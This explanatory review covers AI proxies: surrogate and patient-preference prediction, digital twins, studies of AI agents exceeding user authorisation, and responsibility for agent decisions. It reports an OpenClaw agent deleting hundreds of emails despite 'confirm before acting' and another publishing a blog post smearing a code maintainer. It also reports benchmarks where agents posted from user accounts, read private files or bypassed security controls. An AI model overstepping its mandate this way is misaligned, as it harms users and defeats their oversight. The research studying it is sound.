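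*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), a systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, combined 16 studies of this kind. They covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 pairs of answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had discussed the patient's wishes.

Studies disagree about whether discussing a patient's preferences makes surrogates more accurate. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews studies with a median agreement of 71%, and in one of them, with 50 pairs, surrogates who had had this discussion were considerably more accurate. Surrogates may also make mistakes for reasons other than not knowing what the patient wants. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people wanted to respect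 their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Some of their errors may have occurred because they and their partners had different attitudes to risk, as the diners Nate and Kate did.

A study of stroke treatment, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, shows that high accuracy can mean little when nearly all patients make the same choice. In one scenario, 200 patients chose between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, and their surrogates predicted 96% of the choices correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right 97.5% of the time. The surrogates identified only one of the five patients who didn't want it.

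*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) compared surrogates with a rule based on opinion surveys. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards. In the scenarios where the two could be compared, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than the rest, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%. The rule uses the patient's prognosis but no information about the patient as a person, so the surrogates' personal knowledge seems to have added very little.

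According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, about 30% of patients change their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A surrogate who is right about two-thirds of the time may therefore be closer to the best achievable accuracy than it seems.

### AI predictions in medicine

*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* recounts the history of the "patient preference predictor", which Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed in 2014. It would use a survey of many people about hypothetical treatments to work out how answers vary with age, religion, education and other characteristics. Doctors could then enter a patient's details and get the probability that the patient would want a treatment.

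*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first version built with machine learning. The researchers used data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a European survey on ageing to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. The models were up to 70.6% accurate, and even one that used only demographic data did better than the participants' own partners. As in the stroke study, though, overall accuracy doesn't show how well the models identified people with the less common preference.

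*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* explains that critics of such a predictor think a medical decision should reflect the patient's own values, not correlations with race, age or wealth. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes a personalised version, called P4. It would be a language model trained further on material by or about one patient, such as emails, health records and questionnaire answers. In the paper's example, a 26-year-old woman is in a vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing could suggest that she would accept it.

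*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* argues that a P4 is unnecessary if the patient's writing contains clear evidence about the treatment, since people can read it for themselves, and unhelpful if it doesn't, since the model has nothing personal to go on. This seems too quick because a lot of evidence is indirect, but only tests can show whether a model can use it. Earp and colleagues had not finished a detailed prototype by April 2026.

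Tests of existing language models have given mixed results. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, some of a person's choices between treatments and had it predict others. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five examples to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), giving language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney barely improved their predictions of that person's other decisions. A simple neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions reached 82% accuracy, so the examples evidently contained enough information about the person, but the language models didn't use it well.

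*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to an AI proxy. In workshops, 15 people aged 40 and over told an AI agent built on GPT-4o about their values, such as how much pain they would accept for a longer life. They worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness. In each, they decided whether they would want resuscitation, saw the agent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed. Their feedback went into the next round.

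Participants agreed with the AI agent's recommendation in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%), but they gave that verdict after reading its reasons. The recommendation matched their first choice in only 56 cases (75%). In nine of the other 19, they accepted a recommendation opposite to their first choice. Predicting the group's most popular answer to each scenario would have matched 53 first choices, three fewer than the AI agent. With 15 participants, that difference could easily be due to chance.

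### Digital twins

A digital twin, in this research, is an AI simulation of a particular person that answers questions as that person would. The best-known early attempt is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewer questioned 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. A language model then read each transcript and answered as that person would on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. In 2024 the twins' normalised accuracy was about 85%. According to *Synthetic Personalities*, twins given only demographic facts reached 74%.

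Park and colleagues have since rerun the simulations with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, adding surveys to the interviews and reporting more baselines. The table's last column shows how far each method gets from the baseline (the most common answer) towards people's own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Matches the person's answer | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% | Below the baseline |
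| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 67% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Demographic facts barely help, but an interview closes half the gap, and an interview plus a survey closes two-thirds. Twins given both matched their own person 73% of the time and matched a model that knew nothing about that person 64% of the time, so they captured something individual. An AI agent might not need a two-hour conversation, since accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when researchers deleted 80% of each transcript.

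These results also help answer the dilemma about P4. The interviews contained a direct answer to only about one survey question in ten, but they gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If someone mentions being a full-time student, for example, the model can infer that they probably don't have a boss. A predictor can therefore be useful even when nobody could look up the answer.

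Matching a group's average answer is easier than matching each person's, but less useful to a proxy. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that shuffling twins' answers at random among the people they represent would not change the average. They used twins to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies and found that the twins could reproduce average effects but revealed little about which individuals differed from the average. Newer models and more information about each person helped in some respects, but not reliably.

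*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found something similar when models predicted people's personality traits from their writing. The average error was often low because the models predicted scores close to the typical ones, but this made them inaccurate for people with unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 was a partial exception for some traits. A low average error therefore doesn't show that a model would be accurate for the stranded traveller, who may be one of the unusual people.

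### Questions the twins have not seen before

A strike puts the AI agent in a situation that the traveller never discussed, so the most relevant tests use new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these tests. The study started from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of over 2,000 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions. The dataset's own digital twins had an accuracy of 72%, or 88% when normalised, but many of the test questions came from well-known experiments that might have been described in the models' training data.

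Peng and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article or apply for a particular job, and many used unpublished material. The researchers scored the twins by how close their answers were to the person's own. For example, an answer that is one point off on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.833.

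| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None (the model's own guess) | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Several hundred extra answers about each person thus added almost nothing to accuracy, and the difference from using demographic facts alone could be due to chance. The extra answers did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher or lower than others. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 and 3, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point for each person, but only the full twins put the two people in the right order.

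An AI agent buying a ticket could know that the lawyer cares more about punctuality than the student does and still misjudge whether the student cares enough to pay 460 euros. If a twin always errs in the same direction, the error is easier to correct, because a few of the user's real choices would reveal it. But a correlation of 0.20 is weak, about the same as that between height and intelligence.

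The twins did slightly better with averages. For a typical question, their average answer estimated the whole group's average about as accurately as asking ten people would. In 154 of the 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's, and they were closer to the uninformed model's answers than to those of the people they were modeled on.

Familiar tests can make a twin seem more accurate than it is. People tend to stick with an option someone has preselected for them, which psychologists call the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic published experiment but none in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues think the models probably recognised the classic experiment from their training data. If so, the models reproduced a known finding but could not apply it to a new case.

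Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, which is now well behind the best models, but switching to GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro didn't improve the overall results. Park and colleagues' more encouraging results come from a newer model, interviews, and a survey of attitudes that resembles the material the twins had received.

Their participants also played five economic games with real money, including one in which a player decides how much to give to a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.29 with an interview and survey and 0.27 with only demographic facts. Predicting the group's average for everyone gave an error of 0.28. When people played again, their choices differed from their first ones by an average of 0.21, so better predictions were possible, but the two-hour interview didn't help the model make them. The twins leaned too far towards the choice that earns the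 most money. The traveller's problem is much more like these games than like a survey question, because it involves spending real money in circumstances that nobody has discussed.

The most accurate system in the study, at 75.2%, was a smaller model that the researchers had trained on other participants' answers to the same survey questions. A booking company could do something similar for strikes, which happen often enough for it to learn what thousands of customers chose, but not for a situation that no customer has faced before.

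Predictions may also be more accurate for some users than for others. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, which would favour the lawyer over the student. Richer information may fix this, since the accuracy gaps between education and income groups among Park and colleagues' twins were no larger than the gaps in how consistent people in those groups were themselves.

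### Prediction without authority

Even a perfect prediction would leave open whether the AI agent may act on it. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question, about what the patient would have decided, and a moral claim, that this is what should happen. A predictor addresses only the factual question. (Whether a choice counts as the principal's because they would have endorsed it is also a separate matter.)

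The evidence on human surrogates supports this objection. A daughter who wrongly predicts her father's wishes a third of the time keeps the right to decide for him, even if a statistician has a more accurate rule. Her authority must come at least partly from something other than accuracy, such as her father's choice of her or their relationship. Some patients may care more about who decides than about which treatment they get, and Shalowitz and colleagues think researchers should find out how many do.

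Earp and colleagues answer that P4 would only inform the people who already have authority. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), they say it should ideally not work in isolation, and that a surrogate can check a prediction that comes with a stated reason. If the model cites an email in which a patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate, the family can judge how seriously he meant it. But if the traveller is offline and has named no one else, the traveller's AI agent has nobody to inform and can only act on its prediction or do nothing.

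They also suggest that P4 could predict how a patient would want others to make the decision, including how much to involve the family. This may help a doctor who is wondering whether to consult the patient's sister. But it can't justify letting the predictor decide, because the predictor's authority would then rest on its own prediction.

A better reply is to get permission in advance. Some of the proposal's critics suggested that P4 could draft a patient's advance directive, which the patient would correct and approve while still able to. Similarly, an AI agent could tell the traveller before they go offline, "If there's a strike, I expect you'd want a train for up to 500 euros." Once the traveller agrees, the prediction becomes an instruction. This covers only the situations the agent raises, but it may well raise more than the traveller would anticipate.

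### When AI changes the choice

Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) argue in *The social consequences of AI delegation* that people's choices depend partly on the tools they use to make them. The tests so far instead treat a person's choice as fixed and check whether an AI system matches it. The paper focuses on important decisions in which someone adopts an AI's recommendation or framing without checking it much or comparing alternatives. As more people do this, models will learn from human behaviour that earlier models helped to shape. Removing AI-written text from the training data wouldn't solve the problem, because models influence people's behaviour before anyone records it.

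This could make AI proxies look more accurate than they are. If AI agents always booked the train after a strike and travellers got used to it, the agents would predict travellers' choices very well in a later test, even though they had learned nothing about any traveller. The minority of 30 in the earlier example might shrink to ten, and the system that ignores the minority would then score 90%.

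Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno admit that nobody knows how common this kind of delegation is. Most studies measure people's intentions or self-reports rather than their behavior. People also sometimes reject a machine's advice after seeing it make a mistake. Differences between models, or between the ways people use them, could keep choices varied.

Recording people's choices before they see an AI system's prediction removes the prediction's immediate influence, as Sim and colleagues' study shows, but not the influence of months of earlier use. To measure that, researchers would need to compare regular users with similar people who don't use the system, and such people may become hard to find.

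Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno point out that AI advice can also improve poor decisions and show people options they would otherwise have missed. Some of Sim and colleagues' participants may have changed their minds about resuscitation because the AI agent gave them a good reason. Researchers could test this by asking them again a few weeks later, without showing them a recommendation. If they returned to their first answers, the AI agent probably swayed them without changing what they wanted.

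## Do AI agents stay within what they were authorised to do?

An AI agent may correctly interpret what its user wants and still do something the user told it not to do. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research on AI alignment and safety at Meta, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email and told it to "confirm before acting". It started deleting her messages instead. In Ahmed (2026), *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, Yue describes being unable to stop it from her phone and running to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. International Business Times' *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent afterwards apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again.

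Yue called it a "rookie mistake". She had tried OpenClaw on a small "toy" inbox, then used it on her real one, which was so large that the instruction stopped working. Ahmed mentions "compaction effects", which arise because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once. During a long job, the scaffolding condenses the earlier parts to make room, and the condensed version may leave out an instruction to wait for approval.

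An AI agent can exceed its mandate for several reasons, not all of which amount to disobedience. It may lack the *ability* to keep to a limit, for example because it has lost the limit from its memory. It may *misunderstand* the mandate, perhaps by taking "tidy my inbox" to cover deleting as well as sorting. Or it may understand the limit and cross it anyway, which is a failure to *respect* the mandate. Better memory would fix a lost instruction and a clarifying question would fix a misunderstanding, but neither would help with an agent that disregards limits it understands. Yue's case seems to have started as a failure of ability. It is less clear why her orders to stop had no effect, since they were short and she had only just given them.

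### Testing AI agents on implied limits

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a set of tests built from 44 documented cases in which an AI agent went beyond what its user had authorised. It begins with a milder version of Yue's story. Emily asks an AI agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent gives her a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted some promotions. It exceeded its authorisation because she had asked only for suggestions, but a test that checked only for damage would miss this because she lost nothing important.

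Each test task has an "authorisation contract" made up of the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task, and the actions that count as overstepping. In one task, a user wants to know why some code won't compile and tells the AI agent to consult a forum. The agent completes the task if it reports the right fix, and it oversteps if it posts on the forum from the user's account. In one run, it reported the right fix but also posted on the forum from the user's account, publishing sensitive code.

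The AI agent never sees the list of forbidden actions, and the researchers checked that nothing else in the task revealed the limit. The limits are therefore mostly implied. For example, an agent asked to diagnose an error and read a forum has to infer that it shouldn't post. The traveller's 400-euro limit is easier to recognise because the traveller stated it.

The researchers expanded the 44 cases into 286 tasks, 26 of them about travel, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the AI agent. They list 14 kinds of pressure. For example, an instruction may be vague about where to stop, or an old instruction may still seem to apply. The permitted route may take more steps than a forbidden shortcut. There may be so much material that an early limit gets lost, as in Yue's inbox. Two of the 14 are attacks, in which an outsider plants a command or forges an approval. No technical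 barrier stops the agent from exceeding its authority, but it can complete every task without doing so. The agent can contact a simulated user, who answers questions and refuses anything unauthorised but never gives a warning unprompted.

The tests covered four models, each with three kinds of scaffolding and at two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it acts. The AI agents exceeded their authorisation in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs.

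| Model | Overstepped, low effort | Overstepped, high effort | Overstepped, all runs | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 17.0% | 13.9% | 15.4% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 16.2% | 19.6% | 17.9% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 19.7% | 19.6% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
| GLM 5.3 (Z.ai) | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.7% | 94.8% |
| All four | 19.3% | 19.1% | 19.2% | 92.2% |

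On average, more reasoning made almost no difference, but two models changed in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped less at high effort and Claude Sonnet 5 overstepped more, and neither change is likely to be due to chance. Reasoning may help an AI agent work out what an instruction covers, but it may also help the agent find more things to do and reasons for doing them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation, though one of their examples fits it. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at high effort, had to find a quarterly target in its own workspace. It searched well outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and was still looking when it ran out of steps. Reasoning also can't reveal a preference that the instruction and its context leave open, as with the stranded traveller.

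AI agents that complete more tasks don't seem to overstep their authorisation less often either. GLM 5.3 completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol but overstepped about one and a half times as often. Across the 24 combinations of model, scaffolding and effort, completion rates and overstepping rates were uncorrelated.

The researchers also compared matched tasks. The AI agents overstepped at similar rates whether the forbidden action would do direct harm (17.9%) or not (20.8%), and the difference could be due to chance. They overstepped more under ordinary pressure (23.5%) than when somebody attacked them (17.6%). This may be because developers train models to be suspicious of planted commands, while a vague instruction or a handy shortcut gives them no reason for suspicion. If so, many of the oversteps are misunderstandings. But the tests only record what an agent did, and disregard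 could just as well lead to the same action.

AI agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs where they contacted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of other runs. Asking may have prevented some oversteps, or more careful agents may have asked more often. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it made contact only after the first overstep.

The researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every combination to see how consistent the results were. In 24.3% of cases, the AI agent overstepped at least once in three attempts. If every attempt carried an independent 19% risk, the figure would be about 47%, so the oversteps appear to be concentrated in particular tasks. Weeks of good behaviour on one job therefore give a user little assurance about a different one, as Yue discovered when she moved from the toy inbox to the real one.

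### Oversteps that come from pursuing the task

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an AI agent exceeds its authority because doing so looks useful, with no attacker involved. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a follow-up email to a customer. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also looks through private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

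They divide an AI agent's authority into four parts:

- *Data* is the information it may look at. An AI agent rebooking the traveller's journey would cross this boundary if it read their bank statements to find out what they could afford.
- *Tools* are the capabilities it may use. The agent might have permission to use the traveller's own railway account but not their employer's booking system.
- *Scope* is the job itself, which wouldn't include booking a hotel as well.
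- *Time* is how long the authority lasts. An agent that kept watching fares and changing tickets after it had settled the journey would exceed it.

A single action outside any of these boundaries makes the whole run count as "drift". Cao and colleagues also label why each action is wrong. It may use data for an incompatible purpose, collect more data than the task needs, break an explicit prohibition, or cross an "implicit red line". An implicit red line is a risky step that nobody had forbidden but that a reasonable professional would check first. Buying any non-refundable ticket might cross one, because the traveller had asked for a refundable ticket. Explicit prohibitions are the best test of whether an AI agent respects its mandate, because they are harder to misunderstand.

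Each of the 648 tasks can be completed by a permitted route that takes some effort or by a tempting, unauthorised shortcut. As the AI agent works, its tools return details that make the shortcut look like the natural next step, but these details contain no instructions. Among the models that completed at least 90% of the tasks, drift occurred in 43% to 61% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 92% of the tasks and drifted in 57% of runs. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3%, mostly because it completed just 27% of the tasks.

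Most of the tasks could be completed without drifting. For 86% of them, at least one of eight models did so in at least one run. The more capable models drifted more, perhaps because an AI agent that gets further into a task has more opportunities to drift. Zhang and colleagues found no link between capability and drift, but three of their four models completed about 95% of the tasks, which left little variation in ability to compare.

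Collecting too much data was the most common form of drift for every model, and it tended to happen in the first half of a run. Exceeding the scope or the time limit usually came later. It might therefore help to restrict what an AI agent can read at the start, then check later whether it has already finished. Changing the scaffolding is less promising. When the researchers had one component plan the work and another carry it out, drift by one Qwen model fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among runs that stayed within bounds also fell, from 94% to 23%.

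### From test tasks to ordinary use

The 19% and 61% figures don't estimate how often AI agents overstep in daily life. Cao and colleagues kept a task only if at least two of eight trial runs showed drift, so this selection accounts for some of the high drift rate. They describe the result as a stress test. A person who checked 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them. Zhang and colleagues started from known failures, all from public English-language sources. Most people's requests to an AI agent probably don't contain the kinds of traps used in these tests.

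Other features of the tests could make the rates too low. Both groups looked only for oversteps they had listed in advance, so an AI agent that overstepped in an unexpected way would pass. Zhang and colleagues stopped each run after 35 turns or about five minutes, which may be too short to reveal failures like the one in Yue's case, where the instruction got lost because the job was too big. Their simulated user has a fixed intention and always replies, whereas real users change their minds, give muddled answers or, like the traveller, go offline.

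Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied ordinary use by analysing 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026. They left out pure failures of ability, such as failing to solve a coding problem, and looked for cases where an AI agent carried out a task in a way its user hadn't expected. A model found 6,623 such cases in 4,367 posts, and the researchers sorted them into 23 types. The table shows some of these types.

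| What the AI agent did | Share of reported failures |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 4.2% |
| Bypassed a security control | 1.3% |
| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 1.2% |

These figures are shares of complaints, so they don't measure how many tasks go wrong. Most of the communities are about programming or running one's own models, and people tend to post about whatever annoyed them most. The categories also describe what users saw, which may not match the cause. Yue's case would count as ignoring an explicit instruction, even if it happened because the model no longer had that instruction.

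Users can report only the oversteps they notice, and the worst ones may be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, who each judged five types of failure. Participants expected the types they considered more serious to be harder to spot. Bypassing a security control ranked as the most serious, and needless questions ranked among the least. Of the 17 people who judged security bypasses, 5 had experienced one. Some participants were rating failures they had only imagined, and those who had experienced a failure thought it less serious and easier to notice. Still, the pattern makes sense, because Yue saw her emails disappearing, whereas nothing goes missing when an AI agent reads a private file. If users do miss such oversteps, complaints will understate how often AI agents collect too much data, which was the most common overstep in Cao and colleagues' tests.

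In the survey, the number of participants who had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit, which is a reason not to read the Reddit shares as a ranking of everyday problems.

### Letting users write the rules

Software can enforce a limit without relying on the model to remember or follow it. A spending cap of the kind economists recommend for biased proxies needs this sort of enforcement to work. Someone also has to set the cap, and in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested how well ordinary people set such limits.

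The participants, 113 Americans from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated AI agent through a scripted day of 18 actions that involved emails, calendar entries, a trip to the airport and some tidying up. Eleven of the actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond it, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

Participants in one group approved or refused each action themselves. In the second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten, including all seven oversteps, to the participant. The third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

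| How the group controlled the AI agent | Participants | Requests for approval | Time spent | Oversteps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Their own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest oversteps. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people asked to approve each action. The gap between them and the group with automated review was smaller, and could be due to chance once Yan corrected for the number of comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through and felt strongly in control.

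The rules did little to prevent oversteps because most of them postponed the decision. Participants set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which meant the AI agent had to request permission before acting, and participants usually gave it. Of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group, participants had personally approved 133, and the other 15 happened automatically under an "allow" rule.

When the AI agent asked, this group approved 67% of the oversteps, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Part of that gap could arise because people who strongly objected to something had already chosen "never", so only the more willing were asked. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the group let through 60% of all oversteps even when those blocked by "never" are counted. Perhaps people relaxed because they had written rules, though Yan's data can't show this.

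It is debatable whether an action counts as an overstep once the user has approved it. In the rules group, the AI agent asked 31 people whether it should phone the airport to confirm the flight. All of them agreed, and presumably many thought it a good idea. Yan counts the call as overreach because it wasn't part of the original request. Other approvals seem less considered. Before the simulated day, participants had said what the agent should do in some of the same situations. In 56 cases someone had answered "never" but later set a rule of "ask", and in 24 of those they approved the action. No real money or messages were at stake, so people may have approved actions more readily than they would at home.

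These results also affect how to interpret the finding that AI agents that ask tend to stay within their authority. Zhang and colleagues' simulated user refuses every unauthorised request, while Yan's participants approved 40% to 67% of such requests, depending on the group. Asking returns the decision to the user, but it keeps the agent within the user's original limits only if the user refuses requests that exceed them.

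Better rules are hard to write in advance. Both actions involving private information went beyond the user's request, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking anything the user had asked for. Participants couldn't have known this when they chose their rules, and only 10 of 35 picked "never". A person who picks "never" for spending might find that the AI agent can't pay for the taxi they asked it to book. People might be more willing to commit to more specific rules, such as a limit for each purchase or a list of approved recipients. Yan suggests that software could propose such rules after observing what a user approves.

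### What people want to hand over

Whether an AI agent oversteps also depends on how much its user wanted to delegate. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 American adults who had used AI about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each person considered one task from each area and rated how much of it they would want an AI system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all), if it could do the whole task.

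Travel had the highest average, at 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support had the lowest, at 1.51. Across all answers, 15% favoured handing over the entire task and 16% favoured handing over none of it. Even for travel, only 21% favoured handing over the entire task.

People wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI agent, expected to save money or had already used AI for the task, and less when they feared that life would become less fulfilling. Worries about privacy were common, especially about money and mental health, but once the researchers accounted for the other factors, these worries didn't predict how much people wanted to delegate. This is a little surprising because much of the drift in Cao and colleagues' tests involved data. Respondents may have pictured an AI agent that looks only at the data it needs.

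Wheeler and colleagues describe a preference for "bounded autonomy", in which the AI system does much of the work and a person makes the final decisions. One participant wanted an AI agent to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". The evidence on how common this preference is seems mixed. Only 8.8% of the written answers included an explicit request for review, approval or some other control, while 48% included a request for the AI system to carry out the task or act on the participant's behalf. But someone who writes "book my flight" may assume the AI agent will show them the price first.

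The traveller might well have wanted the same arrangement, with the AI agent free to search but needing permission to pay. In Yan's experiment, 31 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for spending money, but that rule doesn't help a traveller who is offline.

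## Who is responsible for a decision no human made?

Suppose the AI agent buys the 460-euro train ticket, and its user turns out to be the student, who would rather have kept the money. The railway won't refund it. The student points out that they told the agent to buy a flight for under 400 euros, and the company that runs the agent points out that nobody there knew about the trip. The agent made the choice, but it has no money and punishing it would achieve nothing.

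In a more serious case, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the code library Matplotlib, rejected code submitted by an AI agent built with OpenClaw. The agent then researched him and published a blog post that presented his routine decision as prejudice. The person running it later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said the agent had acted on its own with little oversight. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, the doctor and bioethicist Adam Schiavi calls blaming the software in this way "responsibility laundering", and fears that giving AI systems legal personhood would make the excuse official.

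### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think the excuse can be valid. In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". We normally hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had some control over it or could have foreseen it. The maker of an ordinary machine knows what it will do, but nobody can predict everything a learning machine will do after its release. If it does something its makers and users couldn't have anticipated, none of them meets the condition. The machine can't take the blame either, so nobody is responsible.

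Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers didn't intend this, its commander didn't order it, and punishing the weapon makes no sense because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires somebody who can answer for the deaths.

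This argument depends on how specifically someone must foresee a harm to be responsible for it. Probably nobody foresaw that an AI agent would attack Shambaugh in a blog post. But a person who gives software a blog and leaves it largely unsupervised can foresee that it might publish something harmful. We don't usually require more foresight than that to hold someone responsible. A driver who hits a cyclist while reading a text message is responsible without having foreseen which cyclist it would be. Careless users and developers can therefore be held responsible for their decision to delegate, even if the AI agent's choice surprised them.

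Blame is harder to assign when everyone was careful. Suppose the company tested its AI agent on thousands of cancelled journeys, the student gave it a sensible instruction, and the agent still misjudged what the student wanted. Delegating was reasonable, but Schiavi suggests that some responsibility can remain. Doctors sometimes make a justified decision and still feel that they owe the patient something, because no option satisfied all their obligations. An AI agent can write an apology, but it can't bear a penalty or repair the damage, so Schiavi thinks a human has to take on that remaining responsibility.

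Another reply is that several people share the responsibility. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does. Thoma doubts that sharing responsibility settles who should answer for a crash. It does help when several people were each slightly careless, but not when nobody was, because then there is no fault to share.

The law can also make people pay without blaming them. An employer usually has to compensate anyone an employee negligently injures at work, even if the employer chose and supervised that employee well. Legislators could make companies refund purchases that users hadn't authorised, and the companies could spread the cost across their customers. A refund would probably satisfy the student, but compensating the soldiers' families would not satisfy Sparrow, who wants somebody to answer for the killings.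 The gap therefore seems real for blame, at least when everyone has been careful, but the law could close it for compensation.

### Blaming the nearest human

People can also blame someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the human operator may absorb the blame, which protects the system and the company that built it.

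One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots reacted wrongly. They received much of the public blame, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, and it returned control to them at a very difficult moment.

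People can put themselves in this position too. Summer Yue blamed herself when OpenClaw deleted her emails, but she hadn't designed the way it condensed its memory.

Schiavi wants every AI agent that acts in public to have a "human-of-record", a named person who authorised its limits and stays answerable even if the agent exceeds them. This would have helped Shambaugh, who received only an anonymous message. But it could also create the person Elish describes, if a company names a junior employee who is nominally in charge of 200 agents. Schiavi anticipates part of this problem by requiring that the person have real authority and be able to stop the agent without suffering for it at work. They would also need enough time and information to notice when to stop it.

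### How the law treats human proxies

Lawyers have long used agency law to decide who is responsible for the choices of a proxy, or "agent". *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) compares American agency law with the way computer scientists think about software. In law, the relationship begins when a person, called the principal, and an agent both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control.

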